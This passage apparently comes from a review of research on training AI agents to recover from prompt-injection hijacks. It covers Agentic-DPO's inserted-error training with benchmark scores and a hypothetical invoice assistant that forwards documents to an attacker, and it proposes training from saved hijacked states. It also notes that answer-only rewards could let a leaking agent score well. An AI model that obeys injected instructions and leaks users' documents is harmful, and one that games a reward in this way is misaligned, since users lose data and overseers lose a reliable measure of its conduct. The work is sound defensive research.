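*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) puts a mistake inside some of its training runs. The method mainly teaches an agent to prefer an expert's action to the wrong action it would probably have taken in the same situation. As a supplement, Chen and Yuille alter some expert runs by inserting a call to the wrong tool, an error message, and a remark that the call failed and the agent should try something else. These come before the step that the agent has to learn, and the expert's original action follows them.

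The full method worked well on ordinary tasks. On simulated customer service for a shop, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 41.4% of the time with this training, compared with 21.7% after plain imitation and 40.0% after a standard form of reinforcement learning. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as a step of plain imitation, while a step of the reinforcement learning took 13.6 times as long.

Leaving the inserted mistakes out of training lowered the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, from 90.9% to 89.2% on a standard test of tool use. On a version with changed tool names, descriptions and prompts, the score fell from 85.5% to 78.5%. The inserted mistakes seem to make an agent more robust in general. Neither version gave the agent a faulty history, so the scores don't measure recovery.

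The inserted mistakes are also easier to recognise than a hijack, because they make the tool return an error. When the hijacked invoice assistant forwards a document, the tool confirms that the message was sent. An agent that has learned to change course after an error message could take that confirmation as a reason to continue.

### From unsafe answers to forwarded documents

Stopping a harmful answer is simpler than recovering from a hijack. A program can delete an unsafe paragraph before anyone reads it, but it can't recall a document already sent to an attacker. In a text test, the model also has nothing left to do once it refuses, whereas the invoice assistant has to stop forwarding documents, file the invoice and tell the user what it sent.

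The warning signs differ as well. In the work on text, the user's request is itself harmful, so the model can reread it at any point and find a reason to refuse. The invoice assistant's user made a harmless request, and forwarding a document is an ordinary office task, so a guard trained to spot dangerous content would probably not flag either. It would have to check whether anyone with authority had asked for the forwarding.

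None of these training studies starts an agent from a transcript in which it actually obeyed an injection and then measures whether it stops many steps later. AgentSentry's longer runs came closest, but that system cleaned the hostile text instead of training the model to recover.

A closer test would combine Self-ReSET's saved fragments with FATE's working tools. The developer would save the transcript and the state of the inbox after one, five or twenty forwarded documents, and start training attempts from those points. Saved states would also solve a shortage of examples, because an assistant that obeys injections in 1% of runs would provide only about ten hijacks in 1,000 attempts, and fewer still with better prevention.

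Self-ReSET rewards only the final answer, which makes sense when nobody acts on the reasoning before it. If an assistant that takes actions were trained under the same rule, it could score as well for leaking five documents and then filing the invoice as for leaking none. Training would need to include runs in which the user had asked the assistant to send the documents out. Otherwise the assistant might learn to abandon any long series of similar actions, much as the backtracking models sometimes withdrew safe answers.
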